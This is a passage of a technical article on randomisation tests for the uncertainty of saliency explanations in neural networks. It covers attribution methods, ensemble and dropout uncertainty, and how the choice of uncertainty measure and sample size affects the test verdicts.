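# Randomisation tests for the uncertainty of saliency explanations

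## Saliency maps, their uncertainty, and the idea of a randomisation test

A saliency map gives each feature of an input a score that indicates how much that feature mattered to one prediction of a neural network. For a photograph, the features are pixels, and people usually view the map as a heatmap over the picture. For a row in a table of house prices, the features are the columns. A doctor can use a saliency map to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis. An engineer can use one to discover that a network recognises horses by a watermark in the corner of the photograph.

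There are many methods for making these maps, and they often disagree. There is no known correct map to check them against. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, explain this difficulty by noting that an input with $d$ features has $d$ unknown scores and only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many maps fit.

In his lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) reports some agreement that a trustworthy model should both explain its decisions and express a confidence in them. Explanation uncertainty combines the two by attaching an error bar to each score in a saliency map. Researchers make the map many times, from networks that differ slightly, and record how much each score varies. These error bars can mislead as easily as the map itself, so Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024) proposed two quick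 checks in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*. In both, the tester deliberately spoils a network and looks at whether the error bars grow.

### Four saliency methods

The simplest map is the gradient. Write $f_c(x)$ for the score that a network gives to class $c$ on the input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. The gradient map gives feature $i$ the score

$$\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

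which is the rate at which the class score changes when feature $i$ changes a tiny bit. The idea comes from linear models. If $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is just $(w_1, w_2)$, the coefficients that a statistician would look at anyway. A deep network isn't linear, but very close to one particular input it behaves almost as if it were, and the gradient supplies the coefficients of that local approximation. A colour pixel has three gradients, one per channel, and a common convention keeps the largest in absolute value.

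The gradient can be zero for a feature that affected the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a network of a single unit. The unit is a ReLU, the most common building block of these networks, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Their network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the map assigns zero importance to the only feature, even though moving it from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1.

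Integrated Gradients, the method they propose, repairs this by collecting gradients along the way. The user picks a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image, and the method averages the gradient over the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

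In the one-unit example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is their product, 1, which equals the full change in the output. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over steps replaces the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues report needing between 20 and 300 gradient calls.

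They also prove that, among methods that integrate gradients along some path, theirs is the only one that treats interchangeable features alike. This gives the method some support, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that every such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms don't show that a given map on a given network is informative, so that still has to be tested.

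Guided Backpropagation changes the gradient itself. A computer finds gradients by backpropagation, passing a signal from the output down through the layers. Suppose a ReLU received the value $z$ on the way up and now receives the signal $R$ from above. Plain backpropagation hands $R$ down if $z > 0$ and otherwise hands down zero. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a second condition:

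$$R_{\text{down}} = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0]\cdot R.$$

An older method, the deconvolutional network, uses only the second condition. Four invented cases show how the three rules differ.

| Value $z$ into the ReLU | Signal $R$ from above | Plain gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
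| −2 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row matters most, because the unit there is active and lowers the class score, and Guided Backpropagation deletes it. This makes the pictures much sharper, as intended. But the result is no longer a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues note, and the method can't identify features that count against a class.

LIME works without gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed to explain any classifier by fitting a simple model around one prediction. For an image, a program first cuts the picture into patches. It then makes many altered copies $z$ with random patches switched off, runs each copy through the network, and fits a linear model to the outputs, with more weight $\pi_x(z)$ on copies that resemble the original. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, write the fit as

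$$\hat\phi = \arg\min_{\phi} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big[f(z) - \phi^\top z\big]^2,$$

and the coefficients $\hat\phi$ are the map. A well-known relative, KernelSHAP, solves the same problem with weights taken from game theory.

Because LIME draws its altered copies at random, two runs on the same network and input can give different maps. This variation is explainer noise. It comes from the saliency method and would remain even if there were no uncertainty about the network.

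### From one map to many

An uncertainty method replaces a single network with many plausible ones, mostly to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) define this in *probly* as the uncertainty that comes from the learner's lack of knowledge about the right model. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data and would remain even if the true probabilities were known. For example, uncertainty about a coin's bias is epistemic, while uncertainty about how a coin known to be fair will land is aleatoric.

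The most direct way to get many networks is to train an ensemble: $T$ copies of the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The copies end up with different trained weights, so each gives its own saliency map for the same input. This requires $T$ full training runs.

MC (Monte Carlo) dropout produces varied predictions from one trained network. Dropout sets a random subset of a layer's activations to zero during training, and MC dropout keeps doing this when the network makes predictions. Each pass uses a new random mask, so it is in effect a pass through a slightly different network. MC DropConnect masks the weights instead, replacing a weight matrix $W$ with $M \odot W$, where $M$ is a random matrix of zeros and ones and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Mobiny, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *DropConnect Is Effective in Modeling Uncertainty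 of Bayesian Deep Networks*, justify MC DropConnect as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which uses a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single estimate.

Flipout belongs to a family that learns such a distribution directly. Each weight has a Gaussian, with a mean and a spread that training adjusts. The training loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{W \sim q_\theta}\big[\log p(y \mid x, W)\big].$$

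The first term penalises the learned distribution $q_\theta$ for moving away from a prior $p$ chosen beforehand, and the second rewards it for fitting the data. Flipout adds a way to use different sampled weights within one batch of examples, which makes training steadier. To get many maps, one draws new weights from $q_\theta$ for each pass.

If the three random-pass methods draw a new mask or new weights on every call, much of the variation averages out inside each map before anyone compares the maps. This happens because one Integrated Gradients map needs dozens of gradient calls, and one LIME map needs hundreds or thousands of passes. Keeping the same draw throughout each map avoids the problem. Ensembles don't have it, since each member's weights are fixed.

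Whatever the source of the $T$ networks, the arithmetic afterwards is the same. Let $E_t(x)$ be the map from network or pass $t$. These maps together are the explanation distribution for $x$, and each feature gets a mean and a standard deviation:

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} E_{t,i}(x), \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(E_{t,i}(x) - \mu_i\big)^2}.$$

Suppose three networks give one pixel the scores 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is about 0.08. Another pixel gets −0.5, 0.1 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.62. The scores consistently count the first pixel in favour of the class, but those for the second differ even in sign. The standard deviations $\sigma_i$ are the explanation uncertainty. They depend on both the saliency method and the uncertainty method, so it only makes sense to judge the two methods together.

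The idea of an explanation distribution comes from Bykov, Höhne and colleagues' *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, which first circulated in 2021 and appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2025. If a network's weights follow a probability distribution, so does any map computed from them, and one can sample that distribution by drawing weights and computing a map for each draw. They prove that for the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the average of the sampled maps equals the map of the average prediction almost everywhere. The proof relies on differentiation being linear, so it doesn't carry over to Guided Backpropagation.

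They summarise the spread with percentiles. The 5th-percentile map keeps a pixel only if about 95% of the sampled maps support it, and the 95th-percentile map keeps it if even a few do. To test whether the spread was informative, they pasted handwritten digits onto random photographic backgrounds, so that only the digit could help a classifier. With an ensemble of 100 networks, practically all of the positive score in the 5th-percentile maps fell on the digit, against 94% for the average map and 77% for the 95th-percentile map. The areas the networks agreed on were therefore the right ones, although the 5th-percentile maps left most of the digit unmarked. With the Laplace approximation, which draws weights from a Gaussian around the trained ones, the share for the 5th-percentile maps was only 78%.

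This is about as close to ground truth as the subject gets, and it is only possible because the researchers built the images themselves. Bykov and colleagues present the spread as variability under an approximate distribution of weights, and do not claim to have found the network's true modes of decision.

Slack and colleagues measure a different kind of spread, explainer noise. They keep the network fixed and put a Bayesian model on LIME's linear fit, so that each coefficient comes with a credible interval, a range that should hold the true value with a stated probability. They checked the 95% intervals from 100 altered copies against reference values from 10,000 copies. Depending on the dataset, the intervals contained between 91% and 97% of the reference values for their version of LIME, and between 88% and 98% for their version of KernelSHAP. The intervals therefore measure explainer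 noise well. They also prove that the uncertainty about the coefficients shrinks to zero as the number of copies grows. Disagreement between the members of an ensemble remains however many copies LIME draws, so the standard deviation from combining LIME with an ensemble includes both kinds of variation.

### The original tests of 2018

The 2024 checks adapt two that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* for single maps without uncertainty estimates. They worried that people were judging saliency methods by how convincing the maps looked. To show the danger, they compared several maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. Some of the maps looked strikingly like that output, even though an edge detector uses no network or training data and so can't explain any prediction.

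Their remedy borrows from randomisation tests in statistics, which compare a procedure's result on the real data with its result on a version where the relationship of interest has been randomly destroyed. If a saliency method gives the same map for a trained network and for one with random weights, the map can't depend on anything the network learned, so it is useless for debugging that network, however good it looks. A map that does change passes the test, but it could still be misleading.

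They randomised weights in two ways. In the first, which they call cascading randomisation, they replaced trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting nearest the output (output-first order) and continuing until no trained weights were left. This took 17 stages on Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. In the second, they randomised one layer at a time and left all the others as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

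The other test randomises the data. They shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a shoe might carry the label "shirt", and trained the same architecture until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training examples. A network can only do that by memorising, and this one did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They ran the test on MNIST, which has handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, which has small pictures of clothes in the same format.

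Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially under both kinds of randomisation. GradCAM weights each feature map $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient $\alpha_k$ of the class score with respect to that map, and shows $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\big)$.

The maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed when the weights were randomised, and neither did those from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. Adebayo and colleagues applied Guided Backpropagation to an X-ray from a contest in estimating children's ages from their bones, and the maps from a trained network and a network with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable. When a network was trained on digits with shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but they still marked most of the digit as relevant, and a casual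 viewer could have taken them for sensible explanations.

To show why a random network might produce a good-looking map, Adebayo and colleagues work out the case of a single $3 \times 3$ filter followed by ReLUs and a sum. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the surrounding ReLUs are switched on. In a uniform patch of the image they are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same score. Near an edge the pattern is different, so the map outlines edges whatever the filter's weights are. They suggest, more tentatively, that something similar happens in stacks of such layers.

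Adebayo and colleagues' result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether they kept the signs of the scores. They compared maps by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps order the pixels, once with signed scores and once with absolute values. With signs, the correlation between the original map and the randomised one fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. With absolute values it stayed high, as did the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images are that equals 1 for identical images. The bird was still recognisable in the pictures after several stages of randomisation.

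The formula explains this. For a linear model with weights $w$, the Integrated Gradients map is $(x - x') \odot w$, which is the input times the weights when the baseline is zero. For deeper networks it is often close to input times gradient. The input is therefore part of the map, and randomising the network does not remove it. Take four pixels with brightness 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two networks with gradients $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and $(1, -1, -1, 1)$ at those pixels. The maps are $(1, 2, 3, 4)$ and $(1, -2, -3, 4)$. Their absolute values are identical, so the rank correlation is 1, but it falls to 0.2 when the signs are kept. The problem is worse for a digit on a black background, because every black pixel has a score of exactly zero in every network.

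Neither verdict is a mistake. The signs had changed but the outline hadn't, so whether the method passes depends on whether the user cares about the direction of an influence or only its location. Later critics have disputed several of the 2018 verdicts, partly because of such choices of metric and partly because of the order of randomisation.

### From changed maps to rising uncertainty

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye kept the two manipulations and changed what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues had looked at whether the map changes. In the new tests the quantity of interest is $\sigma$, and it has to move in a particular direction. There are two expectations:

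- When the tester randomises the weights layer by layer, explanation uncertainty should rise above its level in the trained network, and keep rising as more layers go. They start at the layer nearest the input, which is input-first order and the reverse of the 2018 cascade.
- When the tester trains the same network on shuffled labels, explanation uncertainty should be higher than in the network trained on the true labels.

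A combination can do well on one pair of tests and badly on the other. If randomisation changes the earlier pixel's scores from 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the map has changed a great deal but the standard deviation is still 0.08, so the combination passes the old test and fails the new one. If the scores become 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5 instead, the average map is unchanged but the standard deviation is six times as large. Guided Backpropagation's poor record in 2018 therefore doesn't determine how it will do in the newer tests, and some combinations that included it passed them in the 2024 experiments.

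Both expectations rest on Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye's premise that explanation uncertainty should be low for a correct explanation and high for a wrong one. Randomising the weights destroys what the network learned about its task, so the maps should become uninformative and $\sigma$ should rise. They call explanation uncertainty "a form of epistemic uncertainty" in this sense.

For predictions, people can test this kind of premise directly. One standard method lets a model abstain on the inputs where it is most uncertain and measures whether accuracy on the rest goes up. When Hofman and colleagues did this on ImageNet, a single ordinary network was highly competitive with most of the dedicated uncertainty methods, so even for predictions, a more elaborate method may not be better at flagging errors. This test is impossible for explanations because nobody has the correct maps to score against.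 Randomisation avoids the need for correct maps by producing a network whose maps can't be informative about the task.

The gradient of a randomised network is "wrong" only as an account of what makes a horse a horse. It still accurately describes how that network's output responds to the input. Bykov and colleagues studied the opposite case, a network that had learned to recognise horses partly by a watermark. The watermark stood out even in the 5th-percentile map. The explanation was stable and, as far as anyone can tell, correct, but the network's reason was bad, so low explanation uncertainty does not rule out a network that relies on bad reasons.

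The premise alone also does not imply that $\sigma$ will rise. Networks that have lost what they learned may produce maps that vary widely, but their maps may also be similar for uninteresting reasons. If the random weights are small, gradients can shrink towards zero because they are built from products of weights. The maps are then all nearly blank, so their standard deviation is very small.

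## Which measure of uncertainty to track

Whether explanation uncertainty rises after randomisation can depend on whether the tester tracks the standard deviation of the scores or the standard deviation as a share of their mean. The second measure can be very large even when the maps are nearly blank. For example, a pixel might score 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 in three trained networks and 0.001, −0.002 and 0.004 in three randomised ones. Its standard deviation falls from 0.08 to 0.002, but rises from 9% to about 245% of the mean.

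### Variance, standard deviation and coefficient of variation

Two other measures are computed from the mean map $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance, $\sigma_i^2$, is the square of the standard deviation, and the coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean.

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye call the quantity in their equation 5 a standard deviation but print it without the square root, so the formula gives the variance. The same formula appears in Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro's *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (2024). The error doesn't affect whether uncertainty rises or falls for a single feature, because the variance and the standard deviation move together, but it can matter when averaging over features. Suppose randomisation changes the standard deviations of two features from 0.1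 and 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.6. The average standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while the average variance falls from 0.41 to 0.36. The same run passes on one measure and fails on the other, so anyone reproducing these tests should check which of the two the code computes.

Both papers write the coefficient of variation as $\sigma_i/\mu_i$. If a feature counts against the class, its mean is negative and so is its "uncertainty". If the mean is close to zero, the ratio explodes. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, avoid both problems with

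$$c_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{|\mu_i| + \kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is a small positive constant. (They compute $\sigma_i$ with $T-1$ in place of $T$, which matters only when there are few maps.)

The earlier pixel, with scores −0.5, 0.1 and 1.0, has a standard deviation of 0.62 and a mean of 0.2, so the plain ratio is 3.1. If the last score is 0.41 instead, the networks agree more closely and the standard deviation drops to 0.38, but the mean drops to 0.003 and the ratio jumps to 113. With $\kappa = 0.1$ the two values are 2.1 and 3.7, which are at least reasonable to compare.

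The constant $\kappa$ has the same units as the scores, so its effect depends on their scale. When whole maps shrink far below $\kappa$, the denominator is practically just $\kappa$, and the coefficient shrinks along with the standard deviation. For the randomised pixel at the start of this section, setting $\kappa = 0.1$ reduces the coefficient from 245% to about 2%. One way to avoid this is to set $\kappa$ at each stage of randomisation to a fixed small fraction of the average absolute score at that stage.

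### A worked illustration with dropout

MC dropout is simple enough to work out by hand, and in the simplest cases the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation behave completely differently. The idealised networks below are only illustrations.

Dropout multiplies each unit by a random $d$, which is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. Most software also divides by $1-p$, so that the average signal stays the same. The rescaled mask $d/(1-p)$ has mean 1 and variance $p/(1-p)$, as an appendix to *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) derives. Now take a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$ with dropout on its inputs. In any one pass, the gradient for feature $i$ is $w_i d_i/(1-p)$, so

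$$\mu_i = w_i, \qquad \sigma_i = |w_i|\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}, \qquad \frac{\sigma_i}{|\mu_i|} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

At $p = 0.5$, the rate that Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye used, the square root equals 1. Weights of 0.5, −1 and 2 then have standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2, so the uncertainty map is the mean map without its signs. If the tester replaces these weights with random ones twice as large, the standard deviation doubles and the combination passes. If the random weights are half as large, it fails. The result depends on the size of the random weights, not on lost information. The coefficient of variation is 1 for every feature whatever the weights are, so the combination can never pass on that measure.

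A hidden layer changes this. Suppose that $n$ hidden units are active for a given input and that unit $j$ contributes $a_j$ to the gradient at one pixel. If dropout acts after the ReLU, it doesn't affect which units are active, and the pixel's score in one pass is $\sum_j a_j d_j/(1-p)$. Therefore

$$\mu = \sum_j a_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

The signs of the contributions affect the mean but drop out of the standard deviation. With 64 active units, contributions all of size $a$, and $p = 0.5$:

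| Positive contributions | Negative contributions | Size of mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient ($\kappa = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | $64a$ | $8a$ | 0.125 |
| 48 | 16 | $32a$ | $8a$ | 0.25 |
| 36 | 28 | $8a$ | $8a$ | 1 |
| 32 | 32 | 0 | $8a$ | infinite |

If the signs are random, the mean's magnitude is typically around $8a$, so the coefficient is about 1. An exact tie, as in the last row, happens about one time in ten, which is another reason for $\kappa$.

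Suppose training gave all 64 contributions the same sign, and randomisation then made the signs random without changing the contributions' sizes. The coefficient would rise about eightfold, while the standard deviation wouldn't change. Real training surely aligns contributions less neatly, but relying on either measure alone still seems unwise. A tester who records the average size of $\mu$ alongside $\sigma$ and $c$ can at least see whether a change in $\sigma$ comes from the scale of the maps.

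Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, did similar algebra for predictions. They took a linear layer of $n$ equal weights and trained it to output numbers with average $\bar y$. At the optimum, the variance of its output is

$$\frac{n\,p(1-p)\,\bar y^2}{(n - np + p)^2}.$$

This formula includes neither the number of training examples nor the noise in the data. They checked it with 500 units and 3,200 training values that averaged 10, and the drop rate affected the output variance far more than the noise did. With a drop rate of 0.5, the variance was 0.21 when the training values had a standard deviation of 1 and 0.25 when they had a standard deviation of 10. With a drop rate of 0.2, it was 0.06 and 0.08. The dropout standard deviation is a doubtful measure of epistemic uncertainty, which should shrink as data accumulate, because the dropout variance doesn't. The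 tests therefore have to use the same drop rate, layer sizes and dropout layer positions in the trained and randomised networks.

Something similar holds for small random changes to the weights in general. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, add independent Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$ to the weights and approximate the covariance of the resulting maps by $s^2 J J^\top$, where $J$ holds the derivative of each map score with respect to each weight. They perturbed the last layer of two small networks, one for handwritten digits and one for the fuel consumption of cars. The formula closely matched the spread of sampled maps for all five saliency methods they tried. In this setting, explanation uncertainty therefore depends on how far the weights move and how sensitive the map is to those changes. Randomising the weights can change this sensitivity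 simply because the new weights have a different scale.

### Separating the networks from the explainer

To separate LIME's explainer noise from disagreement between networks, Chen and colleagues extend the explanation distribution, which Bykov and colleagues had set out for Bayesian networks. Let $q$ be a distribution over networks, and let $\tau_x(\theta)$ be the map that a saliency method gives for input $x$ when the network has weights $\theta$. The explanation distribution gives any set $A$ of maps the probability

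$$Q_x(A) = q\big(\{\theta : \tau_x(\theta) \in A\}\big),$$

which is the chance of drawing a network whose map falls in $A$. Nobody needs a formula for $q$. An ensemble fits the definition because training turns a random start and a random order of examples into a set of weights, and $q$ is whatever distribution results. If the saliency method makes random draws of its own, call them $\xi$, the map becomes $\tau_x(\theta, \xi)$ and its distribution comes from drawing $\theta$ and $\xi$ independently.

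The variance of feature $i$'s score $E_i$ then splits exactly in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(E_i) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(m_i(\theta)\big)}_{\text{model variability}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}_\xi(E_i \mid \theta)\big]}_{\text{explainer noise}}.$$

Here $m_i(\theta)$ is the average score LIME would give feature $i$ if it ran forever on the network $\theta$. Chen and colleagues ran LIME once per network in their experiments, which measures the total uncertainty but, as they point out, can't separate its parts.

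Separating them takes repeated runs on each fixed network. Run LIME $K$ times on each of $T$ networks, with fresh random draws every time, and write $E_{t,k}$ for the score of one feature in run $k$ on network $t$. Let $\bar E_t$ be the average for network $t$ and $\bar E$ the average of those averages. Then compute

$$W = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (E_{t,k} - \bar E_t)^2, \qquad B = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_t (\bar E_t - \bar E)^2.$$

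$W$ estimates the explainer noise, and $B - W/K$ estimates the model variability. Subtracting $W/K$ corrects for the explainer noise that remains after averaging $K$ runs. Suppose three networks, with two runs each, give the scores 0.4 and 0.6, then 0.7 and 0.9, then 1.0 and 1.2. The variance within each network is 0.02, so $W = 0.02$. The network averages are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1, so $B = 0.09$. The model variability is $0.09 - 0.01 = 0.08$, and the explainer accounts for a fifth of the total variance of 0.10. A negative estimate of model variability means there is no detectable disagreement between the networks. With MC dropout, "fixed network" means one mask that stays the same for all $K$ runs.

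There is little reason to expect explainer noise to be the same for a trained network and a randomised one, so the tester can't assume it cancels when comparing them. If a network were exactly linear in LIME's image patches, an ordinary least-squares fit would recover the same coefficients from almost any sample of altered copies of the image, and the noise would vanish. The worse a linear model fits the network, the more the coefficients depend on which copies LIME draws. Randomising weights can change how well the linear model fits, so the total spread can rise even if the networks disagree no more than before.

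The noise can also be large enough to hide everything else. Chiaburu and colleagues report that for LIME and KernelSHAP the measured uncertainty did not fall below a certain level, however small the perturbation. Giving LIME the same random seed for every network is an easy improvement that removes the part of the noise all the networks share. The result then depends on that seed, so it's worth repeating with a few others.

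### Which output, which class, which scale

A classifier produces a raw score $z_k$ for each class, called a logit, and a softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities $y_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. A saliency method can explain either. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how the two gradients relate. Their result, slightly rearranged, is

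$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_i} = y_c \sum_{k \neq c} y_k \left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

When the network is nearly certain of class $c$, all the other $y_k$ are tiny and the gradient almost vanishes. Suppose a trained network gives the right class out of ten a probability of 0.999, and a randomised one gives every class 0.1. Even if the logit gradients stay the same size, the factor multiplying them grows from about 0.001 to 0.09, so the maps and their standard deviation become about 90 times larger. The combination passes the test because the network lost its confidence, which the tester could have seen from the predictions alone.

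Logits avoid this saturation, but adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and that amount may vary with the input. Lerma and Lucas point out that two training runs could therefore produce networks with identical predictions and very different logit maps. In an ensemble, such differences would count as explanation uncertainty even though they don't affect any prediction. Subtracting the average logit from $z_c$ before taking the gradient removes the shared amount without bringing the saturation back. Lerma and Lucas suggest trying the logarithm of the probability, but its gradient also goes to zero as $y_c$ approaches 1.

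The literature does not settle whether probabilities or logits give better maps. Lerma and Lucas mostly favour probabilities, including for Integrated Gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) instead reports better results on logits for methods that integrate gradients, better results on probabilities for GradCAM-type methods, and fluctuating results for plain gradient methods. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the same relation as above for GradCAM maps and describes the choice as unsettled. For the randomisation tests, the saturation problem seems a good reason to prefer logits. The choice doesn't arise in regression tasks such as predicting house prices.

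The choice of which class to explain can create uncertainty even when the networks barely differ. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro distinguish between explaining the predicted class and explaining the true class. In their example, a network labels a surprised face as happy, so the map for "happy" concerns what the network did, while the map for "surprise" concerns what it should have attended to. Consider two almost identical networks for a two-class problem that fall just on opposite sides of the decision boundary, where the logit of one class is minus the logit of the other. If both maps explain the same fixed class, they are practically the same and $\sigma$ is close to zero. If each map explains its own network's prediction, one map is the negative of the other and $\sigma$ is as large as the scores themselves.

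Randomised networks often change their predictions, so if the explained class changes with them, a method will pass the test almost automatically. Chen and colleagues define their framework for a fixed class and use the true class in their experiments. The class that the trained networks predict on average would also work, provided it stays the same at every stage.

Many programs rescale a map to run from 0 to 1 before drawing it. If they do this before computing the standard deviation, the scores $(0.001, 0.002, 0.003)$ and $(1, 2, 3)$ both become $(0, 0.5, 1)$, and nearly blank maps count as much as strong ones. This can be reasonable if only the pattern matters, but a single extreme pixel then sets the scale for all the others. Dividing each map by its overall length is less sensitive to such pixels. Rescaling the finished uncertainty map separately at each stage can't work, because its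 largest value is then always 1 and most of any rise disappears. Chen and colleagues use this kind of rescaling only for display.

Taking absolute values also changes the measure. The pixel with scores −0.5, 0.1 and 1.0 has a standard deviation of 0.62, but this falls to 0.37 with absolute values because the networks' disagreement about the direction of the influence no longer counts.

### From a map to a single number

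Comparing stages usually requires one number per map. The simplest is the average of $\sigma_i$ over all features. The square root of the average variance gives more weight to the few features with the largest spread. Averaging the coefficient of variation is riskier because a feature with a mean near zero can dominate the result. Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Their coefficients are 0.1 and 50, so the average is about 25, almost all of it from the second feature, which hardly matters. Dividing the sum of the standard deviations by the sum of the absolute means gives 0.15, which describes the map much better.

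Chiaburu and colleagues use a ratio of this second kind, which they call the Mean Uncertainty in the Explanation:

$$\mathrm{MUE} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{m\,\|e\|^2}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of features and $\|e\|^2$ is the sum of the squared scores in the unperturbed map $e$. That sum already grows with the number of features, so dividing by $m$ as well makes the value fall as maps get bigger. At the same relative noise per feature, a map of 784 pixels gets a value about 87 times smaller than a map of nine table columns. This doesn't matter when comparing stages on one dataset, but it rules out comparisons between datasets.

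The choice of reference map $e$ also affects what the ratio measures. If $e$ comes from the original trained network at every stage, the denominator is constant and the ratio is proportional to the variance. If each stage uses its own reference map, the ratio becomes a relative measure, like the coefficient of variation.

### How many maps are enough

A standard deviation from a handful of maps is a rough estimate. If the scores of a feature are roughly normally distributed, the relative error of its estimated standard deviation is about

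$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(T-1)}}.$$

| Number of maps $T$ | Relative error of $\sigma_i$ |
|---|---|
| 5 | 35% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 50 | 10% |

Occasional extreme scores increase the error in the estimated standard deviation, and a comparison between two stages includes two such errors. With five maps at each stage and no real change, the ratio of the two standard deviations exceeds 2.5 about one time in twenty. With 50 maps at each stage, the corresponding threshold is about 1.27. A doubling of a pixel's uncertainty in an ensemble of five is therefore weak evidence of a real change.

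Averaging over thousands of pixels helps less than one might expect, because the same five networks produced all of them. If one network is unusual, it is probably unusual across much of the map. Averaging over many test images has the same limitation.

Small samples also bias the estimate. With $T$ in the denominator, as in the 2024 formulas, the standard deviation from five maps is at least 11% too low on average, against about 1% for 50 maps. The bias largely cancels when comparing two stages with the same $T$, but not when comparing an ensemble of five with a dropout network run for 50 passes, where part of the ensemble's apparent advantage in certainty would come from its smaller sample.

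Chen and colleagues prove a bound on sampling error that does not assume a normal distribution. It covers the mean map and other summaries that change smoothly with the maps, but not the variance or the coefficient of variation. For a single summary number at 95% confidence, the sampling part of the bound is about 61% of the full range of possible maps when $T = 5$ and 19% when $T = 50$, so it guarantees very little for a small ensemble. A second part of the bound measures how far $q$ is from the ideal distribution over networks. Running more dropout passes gives a better estimate of what dropout does but does not reduce this second part.

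They also prove that if five networks come from the same random training process, the fifth network's score for a given pixel has a 60% chance of falling between the lowest and highest scores of the other four. This holds for any distribution, except that ties can raise the chance. A band from an ensemble of four networks is therefore guaranteed to cover only 60% of the distribution on average.

### One variance with two readings

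Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye distinguish explanation uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a saliency map, from an explanation of uncertainty, which shows which features make a prediction uncertain. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues started from the second problem in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) and arrived at the same numbers.

They begin with the variance of an ensemble's predictions, $s^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (y_t - \bar y)^2$. Multiplying this out gives a sum of products of two networks' outputs. A product depends on pairs of features, so they attribute $y_t\, y_u$ to the pair $(i, j)$ by multiplying network $t$'s score for feature $i$ by network $u$'s score for feature $j$. When they add everything up, the pair receives

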